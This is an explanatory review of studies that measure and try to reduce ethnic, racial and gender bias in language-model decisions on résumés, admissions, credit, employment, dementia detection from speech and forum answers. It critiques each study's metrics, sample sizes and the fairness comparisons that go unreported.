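Language models can infer ethnicity and gender from the languages and hobbies on an anonymised résumé. *Small Changes, Big Impact* also tests whether these clues affect decisions. Eighteen models compared invented Singaporean résumés containing such details with otherwise identical résumés that lacked them. With ties counted as half a win, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 points on average. Win rates were highest for résumés suggesting Chinese men and lowest for those suggesting Indian candidates. When only the listed languages differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested.

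Deleting names and languages from résumés may not hide an applicant's ethnic background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on 620 invented résumés for jobs in Sydney. Every résumé listed only English, and the versions differed only in community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were subtle.

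The cues barely affected the models' ratings, and suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When Chen and Xiao forced the models to choose between résumés, the models mostly chose whichever came first. The ratio of selection rates in that test was 0.39, which on its own would suggest severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons.

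The forced choice doesn't explain the disparities in Singapore, where the models could declare ties. Languages might explain them, since Chen and Xiao kept languages constant. Their shortlisting test had little chance of detecting bias, because every candidate met the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everyone. Neither audit can be used to estimate how often discrimination occurs in real hiring.

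AI writing tools can add clues about gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, language models wrote German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. The profiles contained no gender information, so the gender clues that survived anonymisation must have come from how the models wrote for men's and women's names. Applicants who use such tools could reveal their gender through wording they did not choose.

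### Editing race and gender inside hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to make résumé screening fairer by editing vectors inside the model rather than the résumés. They added names and pronouns suggesting Black or White men or women to just over 100 real IT résumés, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. With short prompts, the average race gaps in four open models were under 2 points. Adding a job location and a description of Meta's company culture widened the gaps to as much as 12 points, in favour of Black candidates. The gender gaps were smaller and favoured women.

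The researchers found a direction for each attribute by comparing the groups' average vectors on separate, synthetic examples. They then used a projection like INLP's, but set each vector's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead of to zero. They applied this edit to every token at every layer. The table gives interview rates with the Meta description, averaged over four versions of the instruction against discrimination. MMLU is a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

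| Model | Before: Black, White | After: Black, White | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 80.7%, 78.5% | 79.1%, 79.5% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 58.6%, 48.3% | 67.1%, 66.9% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.1%, 81.2% | 86.9%, 86.5% | −1.1 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.5%, 33.9% | 32.7%, 33.2% | −0.1 points |

The edit nearly closed the race gap in interview rates in all four models, but in different ways. Mistral's rate fell sharply for Black candidates and stayed about the same for White ones, while Gemma-3 12B's rose for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That can't explain why both of Gemma's rates rose above the original rate for the group it had favoured, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient.

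The edited Gemma-3 12B had an average gender gap below 1 point, but depending on the instruction, it favoured women by up to 5.4 points or men by up to 3.2.

The same edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, Mistral favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly White universities by 7.6 points. Afterwards, it favoured those from the mostly White universities by 1 point. This suggests that the direction, which was derived from explicit information about race, also captures less direct clues that a word list would miss.

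Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models and invented applicants. They searched for a part of the representation that could be swapped between two applicants with the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. They then replaced that part with its average across races. Before the edit, Gemma 2B accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants in university admissions. After it, the model accepted 58% of White applicants and 63% of Black applicants.

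The bias score measures how much decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under names from four racial groups. It fell from 13.5 to 5.8 after the intervention. An application scores 0 if all four decisions match and either 43 or 50 if they don't, so these averages mean that the name affected the outcome for 27% to 31% of applications before the intervention and 12% to 13% after it.

The edit carried over from admissions to hiring but failed when the researchers presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists. Gemma then accepted fewer than 6% of applicants of any race, compared with about 40% before the edit. In another test, deleting the race information made the model reject every job applicant, which gives a perfect bias score of zero. A developer would need to test an edit with the exact prompt format they plan to use and check acceptance rates as well as gaps between races.

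Karvonen and Marks come closer to real screening because they used real résumés, but most of their prompts had no detailed job description. Neither study has a record of which applicants deserved to be accepted.

### Credit and employment records

*Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to reduce bias without deleting gender from the input. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every training record with the person's gender switched. Concept unlearning changes the language model itself by training it on questions such as "Who are wealthy?" to make the stereotyped answer less probable and the opposite answer more probable. The training also penalises any difference between their probabilities and keeps other answers close to the original model's.

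The researchers turned rows of tabular data into text, with phrases such as "sex is male". They used three open models, either frozen with a logistic regression on top or fine-tuned as classifiers. The table gives the independence gap between men and women, in percentage points, when the models predict whether people in US census data have a job.

| Model | Neither method | Augmentation | Unlearning | Both |
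|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, frozen | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, frozen | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, frozen | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini, fine-tuned | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

The paper's headline 82% improvement is the fall in the gap from 8.0 to 1.4 points when unlearning was added to augmentation for frozen Llama. Unlearning alone reduced the gap by only 15%, and the fine-tuned models improved little or not at all. Fine-tuning may let a model relearn the link between gender and employment from the labels.

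Using both methods raised the frozen models' accuracy by 1 to 2 points on this task and left the fine-tuned models' accuracy almost unchanged. On a second task, predicting income, accuracy also held up, but the independence gap stayed between 29 and 34 points in every setup.

The claim that accuracy doesn't suffer fails on the third dataset, German Credit. With both methods, frozen Llama's independence gap fell from 7.9 to 1.7 points, but its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 70.0%. In the standard version of this dataset, 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so approving everyone would be equally accurate and leave no gap. The fine-tuned models were even less accurate, at 64% to 68%. For fine-tuned Llama, unlearning raised the independence gap from 5.0 to 11.8 points and the equalised odds gap from 13 to 24.

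Of the three tasks, only German Credit resembles a lender's decision. Arzaghi and colleagues also don't report the simplest comparison, which is deleting the sex field.

### Dementia detection

A classifier that detects dementia from speech could mistake differences between how men and women talk for signs of illness. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to prevent this by removing weights from a fine-tuned BERT. They used transcripts of 290 people describing a picture and of interviews with 70 people. Their Dual Filter has three steps:

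1. Fine-tune one copy of BERT to predict dementia and another to predict gender from healthy people's transcripts.
2. Find the weights that changed most in each copy.
3. In the dementia model, set the weights most associated with gender to zero. The developer can choose those that also changed most for dementia, those that did not, or all of them.

The researchers deliberately made gender a misleading predictor. In one test, men were five times as likely as women to have dementia in the training data, and the ratio was reversed in the test data. Setting 10% of the weights to zero reduced the gap in false positive rates from 22 points to 3. AUPRC, which summarises precision at different levels of recall, fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

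The fairness result is less certain than it looks. Each test set had 150 examples, half from women, and only a sixth of the women were healthy. The false positive rate for women therefore comes from only 12 or 13 examples, and one more error would raise it by about 8 percentage points. Many transcripts also appear more than once, because the researchers had to resample small datasets to create the imbalance.

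Equal error rates also wouldn't make a positive result equally reliable for both genders, because five-sixths of the women and one-sixth of the men in this test set have dementia. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for both genders, 95% of the women who tested positive would have dementia, but only 44% of the men who did. The imbalance in the test set is artificial, but dementia incidence does differ between men and women.

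Sheng and colleagues compared the unfiltered model's AUPRC by gender and found an average difference of 0.055 on the picture descriptions and 0.152 on the interviews. They don't report the same comparison after filtering. They also don't report the gender gap in missed cases, which matters if a screening tool is used to decide who gets further tests.

### Forum answers and self-descriptions

H-SAL, the method in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, works out what to erase from what people write about themselves. The task is to predict whether an answer on the Stack Exchange forums received a high score from other users. For each training example, let $x_i$ be the representation of the question and answer, and $h_i$ the representation of the answerer's profile text. H-SAL computes

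$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^\top$$

which measures how the two representations vary together. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in $x$ most strongly related to the profiles, and H-SAL projects out the top 50. New answers need no profile text, because the projection is already fixed.

SAL, the earlier method it builds on, uses attribute labels in place of $h_i$. As a control, the researchers also removed 50 random directions. The table shows selected TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs, which for two groups equals the difference between their TPRs.

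| Attribute and forum | No erasure | Random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name, Stack Overflow | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Display name, Mathematics | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Display name, Super User | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Display name, English | 9.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
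| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and forum, a larger gap in five and an equal gap in two. It beat the random control in 18. The researchers suggest that profile text captures information that a coarse label can't, such as seniority and writing style.

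The control matters on the English forum, where removing random directions reduced the display-name gap more than SAL did and the country gap more than either SAL or H-SAL. The comparison with SAL is uneven because SAL removes only as many directions as the labels support. H-SAL removes as many as the control, so its smaller display-name gap (6.2 points, against 8.4 for the control) is better evidence that it chose useful directions.

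H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The largest loss was on the Mathematics forum in the country test, where accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over chance. Profiles also mention qualifications and experience, and erasing those may remove legitimate evidence that an answer is good.

The votes are real, but they measure helpfulness imperfectly. If users vote for high-reputation members regardless of what those members write, the labels contain the bias that the TPR gap is supposed to detect. The gender labels are also uncertain because the researchers inferred them from display names.

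### Fairness metrics left unmeasured

None of these studies measures sufficiency or compares precision between groups after its intervention. The table lists the other group comparisons they report for decisions or predictions.

| Study | Selection rates (independence) | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Parasurama and Sedoc | No | No |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact* | Yes | No |
| Chen and Xiao | Yes | No |
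| Karvonen and Marks | Yes | No |
| Nguyen and Tan | Yes | No |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | Yes | Both (equalised odds) |
| Sheng and colleagues | Yes | FPR only |
| *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* | No | TPR only |

The tests of language models in hiring and admissions can't measure error rates or sufficiency because the applications being judged have no correct answers. The credit, dementia and forum datasets have labels, so the studies that used them could have compared precision between groups using predictions they already had.

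Parasurama and Sedoc could have made the same comparison with their callback data, but callbacks show which candidates recruiters chose, not which would have done the job well. Equal precision would therefore mean only that the model predicted recruiters' choices equally reliably for men and women.
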